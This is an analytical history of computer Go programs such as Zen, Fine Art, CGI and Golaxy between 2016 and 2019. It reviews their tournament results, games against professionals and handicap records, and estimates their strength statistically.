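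More games against Ichiriki would have narrowed the range only for him. He was one of Japan's best young players but not yet in the world's top ten, so even after a long match, comparing the programs with average professionals or with the top ten would have depended on his rating. He also played both games on one day. Zen's loss to Mi Yuting, one of China's leading players, five days before it beat Ichiriki shows why the choice of opponent matters. Power described both finalists as programs of top professional level. That may have been right for Fine Art, given its record online, but the results of the Cup and the Densei-sen were not enough to establish it.

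### AI Ryusei in 2017 and 2018

The university ended the Cup and the Densei-sen after March 2017. The Igo & Shogi Channel, a Japanese broadcaster that had sponsored both, replaced the Cup with AI Ryusei, which it ran with the university's help. The first AI Ryusei took place in Tokyo on 9 and 10 December 2017, with 17 programs, four of them from overseas by Power's count.

The format was much the same. Igo & Shogi Channel's *Rules* (2017) specify even games, Japanese rules, a komi of 6.5 and 30 minutes for each side. A program that used up its time lost. If a program crashed while the two sides had at least 40 minutes left between them, they started again with 20 minutes each. A crash with less time left, or a second crash, lost the game, so results depended on reliability as well as strength.

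Fine Art, playing White, beat Zen in the final after 248 moves. Tianrang, a Chinese newcomer, took third place by beating AQ, a program by the Japanese programmer Yu Yamaguchi. Abacus, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, came fifth, according to Igo & Shogi Channel's *Result*. DolBaram, which had been runner-up in the 2015 UEC Cup and beaten Cho Chikun with a four-stone handicap, finished last of the 15 programs in the knockout.

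In *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10*, pookpooi (2017) judged both finalists far ahead of the rest. Fine Art and Tianrang had each blundered on the first day, and pookpooi thought them lucky that their programmers still had a night to fix the problem. In a knockout game, they would have had no second chance. Zen was a more dangerous opponent than its two lost finals suggest, because it had won a tournament in China in August.

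The rules may have hurt some entrants more than others. *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting* (Morawiecki, 2017) reports that in a March 2017 game against Mi Yuting, Zen showed an 84% chance of winning when it was already two or three points behind. Kato replied that Zen's value network had been trained under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, while the game used Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. If Black is seven points ahead on the board, White wins by half a point with a komi of 7.5 but loses by half a point with 6.5. An error of that size matters only in close games, which were rare in these tournaments unless two strong programs met.

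For the second edition, on 15 and 16 December 2018, the organisers replaced the knockout. Fourteen programs played a seven-round Swiss system, and the top six then played each other once. This is a better way to find the strongest program than a knockout, because each finalist plays all its main rivals and can lose one game and still win. The organisers also stopped allowing a restart after a crash and let the clock keep running.

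Igo & Shogi Channel's *Result* (2018) gives the final order as Golaxy first, Rn second, LeYouAI third, Natsukaze fourth, Ray fifth and Akira sixth. Rn led Golaxy after the Swiss stage, but Golaxy, a Chinese program that had also won a tournament in China that August, overtook it in the final group, where the two met in the last round. The gap between them cannot have been very clear over the weekend.

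Rn's second place should be credited partly to Leela Zero, because the entry combined Kensuke Matsuzaki's program with Leela Zero's network, as Pascutto pointed out in a reply to Yamashita's *AI Ryusei 2018 result* (2018). Leela Zero's network had been trained with a komi of 7.5, so Matsuzaki added playouts, which can be scored with the actual komi. Matsuzaki found that playouts did not help when the network already had the right komi. Golaxy's developers had dealt with the same komi mismatch by retraining their network for particular komi values, according to Beijing Thinker Technology's *Golaxy Brief Introduction*.

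Natsukaze, Yamashita's new program, also depended on Leela Zero. Yamashita trained its network on 700,000 of Leela Zero's self-play games, though the resulting network was weak at choosing moves. Two of the top four entries therefore drew on the same public project, so their placings are not separate evidence of how many teams could build a strong program from scratch.

### The revived Cup and the turnover among finalists

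The university revived the UEC Cup with new sponsors on 14 and 15 December 2019. Golaxy won again, and AQZ, the successor to AQ, came second. Its backers had announced the project, GLOBIS-AQZ, only that April, as a Japanese effort to catch up.

Fine Art, probably the strongest program of 2019, was not in the Tokyo final in December, most likely because Tencent did not enter it. In August it had beaten Golaxy 4–1 in the final of a world tournament in China, where HanDol came third, Leela Zero fourth and AQZ fifth (Power, 2019, *The Power Report*). In September the Japanese professional Ohashi Hirofumi wrote in *人間×AI 人を超えた先にあるもの* that Fine Art won more than 90% of its games against Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. HanDol and Leela Zero were not in the Tokyo final either. Golaxy's win there is therefore evidence that it was stronger than AQZ, as the August placings had already suggested,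 but not that it had caught up with Fine Art.

| Date | Tournament | Winner | Runner-up | How the previous winner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | UEC Cup | Zen | DarkForest | Crazy Stone came third |
| March 2017 | UEC Cup | Fine Art | Zen | Zen came second |
| December 2017 | AI Ryusei | Fine Art | Zen | Fine Art won |
| December 2018 | AI Ryusei | Golaxy | Rn | Fine Art did not enter |
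| December 2019 | UEC Cup | Golaxy | AQZ | Golaxy won |

Zen and Crazy Stone took turns winning the five UEC Cups from 2011 to 2016, but neither won a Japanese title after that. Six programs filled the ten places in the five finals from 2016 to 2019. No program that reached a final in 2016 or 2017 reached one in 2018 or 2019.

That turnover had two causes. Fine Art replaced Zen by beating it in two finals, which is evidence that it had overtaken Zen. Golaxy replaced Fine Art in a tournament that Fine Art did not enter. None of the top five from 2017 came back in 2018, so the second change mostly reflects which programs took part.

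Program names also changed more than the developers did. Of the top eight programs after the first day in March 2016, only Ray was still competing under the same name in December 2018. But Yamashita had moved from Aya to Natsukaze, and Rn had begun as a version of Ray with a neural network added. Ray was sixth after that first day in 2016 and fifth in 2018, when neither Fine Art nor Zen competed.

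## Zen and CGI in even games against professionals

Zen lost two Japanese finals to Fine Art, but its games against professionals are a more direct measure of its strength than its tournament results. Between spring 2016 and April 2018, it went from needing about two handicap stones to winning even games against some of the world's best players. The Taiwanese program CGI played professionals less often but seems to have improved about as quickly.

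### Two-stone games in 2016

Zen beat Kobayashi Koichi with three stones in March 2016. Over the following months, it played six games against professionals with two.

| Date | Professional | Zen's result with two stones |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | Li Yuanqun | Lost |
| 7 June | Takemiya Yoko 6p | Won |
| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | Lost |
| 26 July | Chou Ping-Chiang 6p | Won |
| 27 July | Cho Hyeyeon 9p | Won |
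| 23 August | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | Lost |

The first result comes from macelee (2016), in the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, and the last five come from computer-go.info. Li was ranked 566th in the world at the time, and macelee writes that Zen led for most of the game and lost only because of a silly endgame move.

Three wins and three losses suggest that two stones was about the right handicap, though six games are too few to rule out one or three. Zen's games against Chou Chun-Hsun on 25 July also support an estimate of about two stones, since it lost to him with two stones and beat him with three a few hours later.

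When Zen lost in August, it was running on a server without a GPU and did not yet use a value network, so the loss is a poor guide to its strength by the end of the year.

CGI played at the same July conference in Vancouver. Taking two stones, it lost to Chou Chun-Hsun and split two games with Chou Ping-Chiang. Zen also gave two stones to three strong amateurs and beat them all, while CGI lost the only game in which it gave an amateur two stones. Zen was probably the stronger program that summer, but that comparison rests on a few games.

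By September, Zen had a value network and had reached 9 dan on KGS in fast games. One contributor to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d* guessed that Zen would rank about 400th among professionals at 15 seconds a move, but only 800th with two hours a side. Another, yoyoma, warned that some opponents were not playing seriously. One had taken a two-stone handicap against Zen and then seemed to give part of it back with odd opening moves.

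### Cho Chikun wins 2–1

In November 2016, Zen played three even games against Cho Chikun, who was 60. Lisy (2016), in *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1*, writes that many considered Cho the best player in the world in the 1980s, but that he was no longer the best in Japan. The match therefore tested whether Zen had reached professional level rather than top-professional level.

Nihon Ki-in's *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016) lists the conditions as Japanese rules, a komi of 6.5, and two hours per side followed by three renewable 60-second periods. In the thread *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)*, trout wrote that Zen ran on a single machine with 44 processor cores and four Titan X graphics cards, and pookpooi reported that Aja Huang of DeepMind expected Zen to win 3–0 or 2–1.

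In the first game, Cho tried an opening he had probably never played, hoping Zen would handle it badly. Zen led through the opening and the middle game, then made a mistake in the endgame and lost. It won the second game by killing one of Cho's groups.

Zen made an early mistake in the third game and had to catch up. According to notes from the University of Alberta, Zen's estimate of its winning chances was 64% at move 137 and 48% after move 164. The earlier figure was too high because Zen's playouts missed Cho's best defensive moves. Cho cut off a large group at move 167, and Hideki Kato, who was operating the program, resigned.

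Some spectators suspected that Kato had resigned too soon, because the broadcast still showed Zen with a 60% chance of winning. The user idontgetit replied in *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)* (2016) that Zen's actual figure was 50.1%, and that its real chances were below 40% because it tended to overestimate them. Ke Jie and Tang Weixing, another leading Chinese professional, played out continuations in which Zen had no chance, so the resignation probably did not change the result.

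Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, judged that Zen was playing at a professional level and approaching the strength AlphaGo had in March 2016. In American Go E-Journal's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen 2-1; Michael Redmond’s Commentary* (2016), he praised its openings and its judgement in open areas that even top professionals find difficult, but said it made local mistakes.

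Redmond based his estimate on the moves. The score can't confirm or refute it, because one win in three games is consistent with anything from a 2% to an 86% chance of beating Cho in each game. Unless Zen was unlucky, its loss to Cho suggests it was still weaker than AlphaGo, which had beaten a much stronger opponent 4–1. In *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)*, pookpooi estimated Zen's strength lower than Redmond did, as equal to that of the single-machine version of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

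Zen had still improved since the summer. In late 2016, running on a server with one graphics card, it also beat Ha Yongil 6p in an even game at 30 seconds a move. The German amateur 6-dan Franz-Josef Dickhut had beaten Zen 3–1 in 2015, but a year later Zen beat another German amateur 6-dan, Lukas Krämer, by the same score.

### Three top professionals in three days

In March 2017, the Nihon Ki-in held a world championship between Zen and one leading professional each from China, South Korea and Japan. Each player had three hours per game. CWI's *World Go Championship 2017* records that Zen lost to Mi Yuting on 21 March and to Park Junghwan on 22 March, then beat Iyama Yuta on 23 March.

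Zen's estimate of its chances against Mi was wrong because its value network was trained with a komi of 7.5. A new network could not be ready overnight. Pascutto pointed out in Morawiecki's mailing-list thread that training one takes two to four weeks, and that getting enough games with a different komi is harder.

For the game against Park, Kato's team instead set the komi to 5.5 in Zen's software. Zen was White, so this setting credited it with fewer points than it would actually receive, which should have offset the error. Kato thought the adjustment worked, but Zen lost a winning position by giving away points in the endgame.

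Kato traced the collapse to three black stones in the upper left, which Zen treated as dead although it could not capture them. Once its search detected the error, Zen played several useless moves inside its own territory. Programmers call this the horizon effect, in which a search with limited depth selects moves that push a loss just past that depth. The value network then wrongly evaluated a nearby group as alive in seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other.

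When Kato later gave Zen the same position with two minutes to think, it always chose a normal move. In the actual game, its search tree was much larger. Kato suspected that Zen had searched deeply enough to find a line leading to the false seki, which looked like a sure win, and had played towards it. If so, extra thinking time made the move worse, because the deeper search reached a position that the network misjudged.

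Zen had no such trouble against Iyama. Redmond estimated that it led by about ten points near the end, according to a user in *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017* (2017). Three days later, Zen beat Ichiriki Ryo in the Densei-sen.

Kato estimated that this version would be about one stone weaker on a gaming PC with one graphics card, and two or three stones weaker on a laptop. Buyers of the commercial program would therefore have faced a weaker opponent than Iyama did.

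### A place in a human tournament

Zen's next even game was an exhibition in Tokyo on 29 April 2017 against Fujisawa Rina, who held the Women's Honinbo title. Zen won as Black in 159 moves (Power 2017, *The Power Report (3)*). Each side had about 45 minutes.

In June, Zen entered the MLily Cup, an international tournament in Beijing with a first prize of 1.8 million yuan. The organisers seeded it like any human player. Ke Jie objected, according to the headline of Yicai Global's *Ke Jie Is Opposed to Japanese AI Go Player DeepZenGo's Participation* (2017). American Go E-Journal's *MLily* (2017) relayed a report that future Chinese tournaments would not admit programs. Such a ban would have removed a useful source of evidence, because professionals in a tournament play for money and a place in the next round.

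Zen beat Shin Minjun 5p of South Korea in the first round and lost by half a point in the second to Wang Haoyang 6p of China, a strong opponent who had just knocked out Shin Jin-seo. The tournament used Chinese rules, so the komi problem from March should not have affected Zen. In the forum thread *Final Stage of 3rd MLily Cup Begins on June 19th*, event_horizon thought Zen's opening might have been a masterpiece, but that serious errors around moves 74 and 164 had decided the game. By that account, Zen lost the game before the endgame, which it played better than it had against Mi and Park.

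### Chou Chun-Hsun again

Chou Chun-Hsun played two even games against Zen and two against CGI at a conference in Naples on 12 July 2017, and lost all four.

These games are some of the best evidence of improvement because both programs had lost to the same opponent, Chou, with two stones in the summer of 2016. If either had still needed two stones, it would have had at most about a 2% chance of winning both its even games. The Densei-sen comparison lacked this control because it involved two different opponents, Kobayashi and Ichiriki.

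Some of the gain probably came from better hardware, at least for Zen, which had no GPU in its last game against Chou in 2016. computer-go.info does not list the machines or time limits for Naples.

The games are much weaker evidence of the level CGI had reached. CGI beat Chou 2–0, which gives a lower bound of 22% on its chance of beating him, and the site lists no other even game between CGI alone and a professional. The games also don't show whether CGI had caught up with Zen. Both programs played at Ordos in China a month later, which allows a better comparison.

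### The retirement games of 2018

Zen played its last three public games against professionals in Beijing, Seoul and Tokyo in spring 2018. They were even games under Japanese rules, with three hours per player.

Zen's third opponent in the series was Cho Chikun, listed for 7 April in the official rules of the organiser, Dwango (*囲碁電王戦 FINAL 対局ルール*). macelee's first post in the forum thread *DeepZenGo to retire?* named Iyama instead, but Uberdude confirmed in the thread that Zen had played Cho and won in under 100 moves. Zen's win over Iyama was in March 2017.

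Mi Yuting beat Zen by resignation on 24 March, according to Go4Go, a database of professional games. According to macelee, Zen built up a huge lead, and other programs put Mi's chance of winning at only about 20%. Zen then made exchanges that no human would play, and finally lost a ko.

A ko is a position in which the two sides could recapture the same stone forever, so the rules require a player to move elsewhere before taking the stone back. The player with more threats that the opponent must answer therefore usually wins the ko. Zen had too few threats left, which macelee blamed on its earlier exchanges.

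On 1 April, Zen beat Park, who resigned about 15 points behind. Uberdude remarked that Park could reasonably have played on, since Zen was known for spoiling won games, though a 15-point lead would have been hard to lose.

### How Zen lost its leads

From its game against Li in 2016 to its game against Mi in 2018, commentators said Zen opened strongly but made errors when it was ahead. Like AlphaGo, Zen gave up points when ahead, which is harmless as long as the program correctly evaluates its position as still winning.

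Zen's evaluations were less reliable. Using the wrong komi could make a small loss look like a win, and misreading groups caused larger errors. Once Zen had given up its spare points, it had no margin for either kind of mistake. The same error in the opening would have mattered less because Zen would have had more of the game left to recover.

The mismatch between rules persisted in October 2017, when Zen lost an online game by half a point under Japanese rules. Because of a seki, it would have won under Chinese rules. johnsmith, who posted the game in *DeepZenGo thread* (2017), took this as a sign that Zen was still playing by Chinese rules whatever the server used.

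Zen was still hard to beat despite its late mistakes, because professionals first had to stay close enough for a mistake to matter. Iyama did not, and neither did Park or Cho in 2018. But descriptions of Zen's openings overstate its overall strength. Redmond called it a top professional in the opening and middle game in the same week that it lost to Mi and Park.

### The record by year

The totals below cover Zen's even games against professionals at organised events, including the Densei-sen. They exclude its game at the European Go Congress in August 2017, where Zen and a version of Leela each played one professional. Computer-go.info gives their combined score as 1–1 but doesn't make clear which program won.

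| Year | Two or three hours a side | Shorter or unlisted time limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1–2 | 1–0 | 2–2 |
| 2017 | 1–2 | 5–1 | 6–3 |
| 2018 | 2–1 | None | 2–1 |
| All | 4–5 | 6–1 | 10–6 |

Zen's strongest opponents, Mi, Park and Iyama, all played it at three hours a side, so its better results in the second group of games do not show that short time limits helped it.

Even Zen's full record does not pass the test for professional level. A program with exactly a 50% chance in each game would win at least ten out of 16 about 23% of the time, and the 95% lower bound on Zen's chance of winning a game is 39%. However, Zen faced a demanding mix of opponents, with five of the 16 games against Mi, Park or Iyama. A program that wins more than half its games against such a mix is probably at least as strong as an average professional. The record reasonably suggests that Zen had reached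 professional level by spring 2017, but does not prove it.

Against Mi, Park and Iyama, Zen won two games and lost three. A program at top-professional level would score about the same, but the result is also consistent with anything from an 8% to an 81% chance of winning each game. The yearly totals are too small to show any improvement between 2016 and 2018.

Zen clearly was not superhuman in March 2017, since two losses in three games against top professionals are enough to fail that test.

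Zen came closest to meeting the threshold for superhuman strength that October, in fast games on the Tygem server. In *DeepZenGo thread*, pookpooi counted 202 wins in 216 even games for version 15.4. The 95% lower bound on its chance of winning is just over 90%, which would be enough if the opponents had all been among the best players in the world, but they were not all that strong. Some were probably not even professionals, and one user had heard that one of the accounts belonged to Fine Art.

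Zen won four of its six games against Park's account, the strongest opponent the users identified. With so few games, the lower bound on Zen's win rate against that account is only 27%. Zen also gave a two-stone handicap to an account called CHAH and won three of five games, but the thread does not establish who CHAH was. All these games allowed ten minutes a side and then 30 seconds a move, which favours a program. Five months later, with three hours to think, Mi came back from far behind to beat Zen.

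## Fine Art's online games and its two-stone games

Zen played 16 even games against professionals at organised events. Fine Art played few such games before 2018, but by March 2017 it had played more than 500 on Fox Go, an online server used by professionals from China, Japan and South Korea. A record that large can show improvement within weeks. But many of the games were fast, and Tencent, which made Fine Art, also runs the server. From mid-2017, Fine Art also gave strong players handicap stones there.

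### From 5 kyu to a world champion in eight months

Fine Art began with a message on 28 January 2016, as the AlphaGo paper came out. Yao Xing, a Tencent vice-president, asked the engineer Liu Yongsheng whether he was confident he could build a Go program, according to Liu's 2017 interview with the technology news site Synced. Liu knew little about Go programs and spent his New Year holiday reading about them. He had a demo by 4 March.

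The dates below are Tencent's own, as given by Synced and by a timeline in Uberdude's forum thread on the 2017 UEC Cup.

| Date | Fine Art's progress |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2016 | First demo, about 5 kyu |
| End of June | Stronger than amateur 6 dan |
| August | First games on Fox, under another name |
| 23 August | First win over a professional |
| 4 September | Eight straight wins over Ko Reibun, a professional |
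| 1 November | First games under its own name |
| 2 November | Win over Jiang Weijie, a world champion |
| 19 November | 1–1 against Ke Jie |
| 28 November | 5–1 against Park Junghwan |
| From 14 February 2017 | About 90% wins against national and world champions |
| 3 March 2017 | First 10-dan rank on Fox |

Fine Art gained more than ten amateur grades in under four months. The AlphaGo paper probably saved Tencent a lot of time, since Liu said Fine Art's architecture more or less follows it. Tencent also put 13 people on the project and brought in Luo Xihe, a 9-dan professional, as a training partner. Liu said Fine Art had a centralised and a distributed version of similar strength, and that the distributed one used fewer resources than DeepMind had published for AlphaGo, but he gave no hardware figures.

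The dates of Fine Art's first wins over a professional and a world champion are weak evidence, because Tencent does not say how many games it lost to such players beforehand. Eight straight wins over Ko would normally put Fine Art's chance of beating him above 69%, but that bound doesn't hold here because Tencent picked the run out of a longer record.

The November games against Ke and Park are more informative. A program that only broke even with ordinary professionals would be much weaker than both of them. If it had a 30% chance of winning each game, it would win six or more out of eight only about 1% of the time. Tencent chose which days to report here too, so the true probability is higher, but Fine Art had probably reached professional level by the end of November 2016.

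### Why the 76% average is misleading

Fine Art had won about 76% of its games on Fox by 9 March 2017. China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017) gives 388 wins in 509 games, while Synced gives 406 in 534. Neither source explains the difference. China Daily dates Fine Art's debut to November, and Synced mentions earlier games under other names, so Synced's total may include some of those.

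Either total implies that Fine Art led its average opponent by about 200 Elo points, with a 95% lower bound of about 73% on its chance of winning. The opponents included more than 100 well-known players, among them Ke, Park, Gu Li and Chang Hao.

The main problem is that the average combines results from different versions over several months. A program that won 65% of its first 280 games and 90% of the next 229 would also finish with 388 wins in 509, but its lead by the end would be about 380 points rather than 200. These figures are only an illustration, because Tencent did not publish the number of games before and after 14 February. The games against Ke show the same pattern.

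Tencent counted 16 wins for Fine Art in 21 games against Ke. *Ke Jie vs Fine Art* (Amtiskaw, 2017) collects 21 of their games from Fox, which another user, ez4u, reviewed in date order. By ez4u's rough count, Ke won seven of the eight games up to 10 February, and Fine Art won all 13 from 14 February on. That gives Fine Art 14 wins, two fewer than Tencent counted. ez4u put a question mark after both scores, so either count could be wrong.

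| Games against Ke Jie | Fine Art's score | Bound on its winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 February 2017 | 1–7 | At most 47% |
| From 14 February 2017 | 13–0 | At least 79% |

The two bounds are about 250 Elo points apart. If Tencent's total is right and the later games were all wins, the earlier score was 3–5 and the jump was smaller. Splitting a record after looking at the results can exaggerate a change, but Tencent's timeline gives the same date for the improvement. Quartz reported an update in February.

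Fine Art had reached top-professional level by March 2017, since its thirteen straight wins over the world number one are enough to pass that test. Showing superhuman strength takes 29 straight wins. The 90% win rate that Tencent reported is right at the superhuman threshold, but a lower bound on the true win rate can't be calculated without the number of games.

Fine Art's 10-dan rank adds little evidence that it was superhuman. Fox awarded the rank for winning at least 18 of the last 20 games against 9-dan accounts, and a player who keeps trying can reach that score during a lucky stretch. Ke later earned the same rank, so it does not distinguish a superhuman program from the best human.

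### Longer games in April 2017

Fast games favour programs because people make more mistakes when they have little time to read out a fight. According to a comment that Uberdude quoted in Amtiskaw's thread, Fine Art's 90% win rate came from games at 30 seconds a move. In a series in April 2017, leading Chinese players on Fox each had 60 minutes, followed by three one-minute periods.

Fine Art lost the first game to Dang Yifei, then won the next seven, according to Bohdan's *FineArt against Chinese pros* (2017) and a reply in the same thread. By 20 April, pookpooi had counted 16 wins and 3 losses for the month. Fine Art also played quickly, with more than 45 minutes left when its opponents had used up their hour.

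A score of 16–3 is an 84% win rate, with a lower bound of 64%. The games show that Fine Art's lead over strong professionals did not depend on short time limits, though nineteen games are too few to tell whether the longer limit changed its win rate by a few percentage points.

The losses involved opponents killing Fine Art's groups. Bohdan wrote that Fine Art had failed to see that Dang could kill one of its groups, and advised players to make the fighting as complicated as possible. Professionals had also beaten earlier versions by killing large groups. David Wu, who later created KataGo, wrote under the username lightvector that this might be a weak point because a value network is good at judging the whole board quickly, but whether a large group lives depends on an exact sequence of moves, which the program still has to search for.

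### One loss in a hundred

Between 15 and 23 November 2017, an account whose name means "as expected" won 99 of 100 games on Fox, losing only to Ke. *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable* (kris, 2017) identified the account as a new version of Fine Art, although pookpooi noted in the thread *Pros making progress against AI* that nobody had confirmed this.

In the hundredth game, Fine Art gave two stones to its version from the March UEC Cup and won. Against people, it won 98 of 99 games, which gives a lower bound of 95% on its win rate. Fine Art would have easily passed the superhuman test if its opponents had been the best players in the world.

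Many of Fine Art's online opponents were probably not professionals. All had 9-dan accounts, but the user sorin wrote in the thread *19th Nongshim Cup* that many accounts at that rank could belong to amateurs ranked about 5 or 6 dan in Europe. The games were also extremely fast, with time limits of one minute followed by three 30-second periods. The run is strong evidence that Fine Art had improved since the spring, but weaker evidence of how it would do against Ke or Park in a serious match.

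### What a two-stone handicap means

Nate Morse, a Go teacher Lantz interviewed in *go lives* in 2026, put the advantage of two handicap stones at about 18 points, and 羊城晚报 put it at about 17. The program must make up that deficit during the game to win.

By July 2017, Fine Art had begun giving opponents two to four stones on Fox, using several teaching accounts. Two of these accounts had early records of 68–22 and 19–12. event_horizon (2017) noted in *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d players* that the few professionals among Fine Art's opponents were mostly inactive or had low ratings.

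That autumn pookpooi counted recent games by two of the accounts. In most of these games, each player had 20 to 60 minutes, followed by one-minute overtime periods.

| Handicap | Games counted | Fine Art's win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stones | 100 | 78% | +220 |
| 3 stones | 100 | 65% | +108 |
| 4 stones | 50 | 44% | −42 |

A fair handicap against these players was therefore between three and four stones. Each extra stone reduced Fine Art's advantage by only about 130 rating points, well below the 200 to 300 that other estimates give for strong players. Weaker opponents may have taken more stones, which would make a stone look less valuable than it is.

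### Thirty wins in 34 games

Tencent upgraded Fine Art again on 10 January 2018. It then played 34 games against professionals, giving them two stones each time, and won 30, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. On 17 January it gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in 77 moves. Ke conceded that Fine Art was as strong as he was even with that handicap.

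In even games, a 30–4 score would support only a 75% lower bound on Fine Art's chance of winning, well short of the superhuman threshold. The same score is much stronger evidence when Fine Art gives its opponents two stones. The table adds the value of that handicap to the 75% lower bound to estimate how Fine Art would do in even games against the same opponents.

| Elo value of one stone | Value of a two-stone handicap | Fine Art's chance in an even game |
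|---|---|---|
| 130 (the 2017 Fox games) | 195 | 90% |
| 200 | 300 | 94% |
| 300 (Labelle's estimate) | 450 | 98% |

Even the lowest estimate reaches 90%, so the two-stone games are firmer evidence than the 98 wins in November. Less is certain about the November opponents, and a stronger program could hardly have scored better against them.

But the opponents still matter, because a top professional can also beat a weak one after giving two stones. Uberdude noted in the Nongshim Cup thread that Lee Sedol had beaten the Western professionals Andy Liu and Catalin Taranu with that handicap. Liu, a 1-dan, said he consistently lost to Fine Art with two stones and won with three. Two-stone wins over players like Liu alone would not show superhuman strength.

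The International Go Federation names only Ke among the January opponents. If the 34 opponents were on average 300 Elo points weaker than Ke, Fine Art's 88% win rate would correspond to about 57% in two-stone games against him. Fine Art would still be superhuman, since it would win most games while giving the best player a handicap. But the lower bound of 75% would correspond to only 35% against Ke, which is too low to show that. The 34 games alone do not prove that superhuman play had arrived by January 2018, but that date is reasonable, especially given Ke's own loss and his comment.

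### Later two-stone games

Ten months later Fine Art lost a serious two-stone game to Li Qincheng, a 9-dan professional. Li had beaten Ke in Tencent's 2018 tournament before playing Fine Art on 21 November, apparently with two hours a side. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, called the win convincing. The game turned into an early fight in which Li had a clear task that a person could read out, so Fine Art could not use its better judgement of the whole board.

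Another user, John Fairbairn, believed that Li had still given komi, which would have reduced his advantage to about one stone and made his win more impressive. Either way, one loss is compatible with the January record, since a program that wins 88% of its games loses about one in eight.

A program trained only on even games also estimates its chances as very low at the start of a two-stone game. Uberdude found that one version of ELF OpenGo put White's chances at 0.4% and one version of Leela Zero put them at 12%, with White still receiving 7.5 points of komi. Programs normally resign when their estimate is below about 5% or 10%, so some would resign on the first move unless their operators changed the setting. Fine Art seemed to follow a different rule on Fox, resigning if it had not caught up enough by about move 100.

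Later reports from Fox agree with the January score. In the thread by Vargo and colleagues, a user wrote in 2021 that Onishi Ryuhei, a strong Japanese professional, had played about 200 two-stone games against Fine Art at a minute a move and won around 10%. Playing the same program that often should have helped Onishi find its weaknesses. Morse also told Lantz that Fine Art wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals, and slightly fewer against the very best. Both figures are approximate, and neither source lists the games.

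### How far to trust the Fox games

Tencent had an interest in publishing good results, and its timeline leaves out the bad days. But other people could see the games on Fox, and Amtiskaw, kris and pookpooi all collected or counted them independently. The largest discrepancy they found, relative to the number of games, is the two-game difference over Ke's record, which does not affect the conclusion that Fine Art overtook him in February 2017.

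It is harder to know how seriously the professionals played. No title was at stake in most of the games, and Tencent used professionals to help it find mistakes, so some opponents may have experimented with odd moves, which would inflate Fine Art's score. Experiments could also help the professionals, since they taught them to attack large groups. Before November 2016, when Fine Art used other names, its opponents may not have known they were playing a program.

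Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 suggests that serious conditions can make a large difference. If Shin had the 10% chance per game that Morse gives professionals in two-stone games against Fine Art, his chance of winning at least two of three games would have been less than 3%. The comparison is not exact, because Shin is stronger than most of Fine Art's opponents and, according to Morse, the organisers had turned down KataGo's special settings for handicap games. Still, Shin had plenty of time and a large prize at stake, and most players on Fox had neither.

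The number of games cannot correct for such differences, but it makes luck an unlikely explanation for Fine Art's improvement. The named opponents also make it unlikely that Fine Art was merely beating weak players. The best check on the faster games is the set of 19 played in April 2017, when each professional had an hour. Fine Art won 16 of them.

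## The World AI Go Open of August 2017

Fine Art was the favourite at the 2017 World AI Go Open but finished third, behind Zen and CGI. According to the International Go Federation's *2017 CITIC Securities Cup, the 1st World AI Go Open*, the Chinese investment bank CITIC Securities sponsored the event, which took place in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, on 16 and 17 August. The Open was part of the first Chinese Go Congress, which drew 5,000 people, most of them amateurs.

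Twelve programs took part, but AlphaGo, DarkForest and Crazy Stone were absent. Okun (2017) explained in *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition* that AlphaGo had retired in May and that Facebook was no longer actively working on DarkForest.

### The results

On the first day, five Swiss rounds reduced the field to eight. The second day was a knockout with one game per match. The winner's prize was 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000). Uberdude posted the results in the forum thread *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017* (kris, 2017).

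| Program | From | First day | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGI | Taiwan | 5–0 | Lost the final to Zen |
| Fine Art | China | 4–1 | Lost a semifinal to Zen, finished third |
| Zen | Japan | 3–2 | Won |
| Tianrang | China | 3–2 | Lost a semifinal to CGI, finished fourth |
| Rayn | Japan | 3–2 | Lost a quarterfinal to Tianrang |
| DolBaram | South Korea | 3–2 | Lost a quarterfinal to Zen |
| Leela | Belgium | 2–3 | Lost a quarterfinal to CGI |
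| AQ | Japan | 2–3 | Lost a quarterfinal to Fine Art |
| Golois | France | 2–3 | Did not qualify |
| Abacus | China | 2–3 | Did not qualify |
| MuGo | United States | 1–4 | Did not qualify |
| Oracle | China | 0–5 | Did not qualify |

CGI beat Zen in the second round and Fine Art in the fourth, and Fine Art beat Zen in the fifth. Zen beat both programs the next day.

In the semifinal, Fine Art tried to rescue two stones that Zen had almost captured. Zen attacked them, and the rest of the game was a fight over whether they would live. About a hundred moves later, Fine Art's stones in the centre were dead. Professionals had also beaten Fine Art in April by killing its groups.

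The final was closer. Gong and Guo report in *China comes second in first World AI Go Open* that CGI killed ten of Zen's stones and that most spectators thought it was ahead in the first half of the game. CGI then made a serious mistake at move 203, and Zen, which had often lost games through its own late mistakes, won. Uberdude suspected that CGI had overestimated the move's value by including three stones that it would capture with a later cut. The cut failed because of a snapback, a capture that lets the opponent immediately take the capturing stones.

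### Five games among three programs

The top three played five games among themselves. CGI won two and lost one, Zen won two and lost two, and Fine Art won one and lost two.

Three equally strong programs could easily have produced these scores. Zen won one of its two games against each of the others, which would happen a quarter of the time if every game were a coin toss. But Fine Art could also have been clearly the best of the three and done worse than usual.

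| Fine Art's chance in each game | Its lead in Elo points | Chance of winning at most one game in three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 65% | 108 | 28% |
| 76% | 200 | 15% |
| 90% | 382 | 3% |

Only the last row fails the 5% standard, so the games rule out little besides a lead of more than about 320 points. An equal program is only 1.6 times as likely to win exactly one of three games as a program with a 65% chance in each game.

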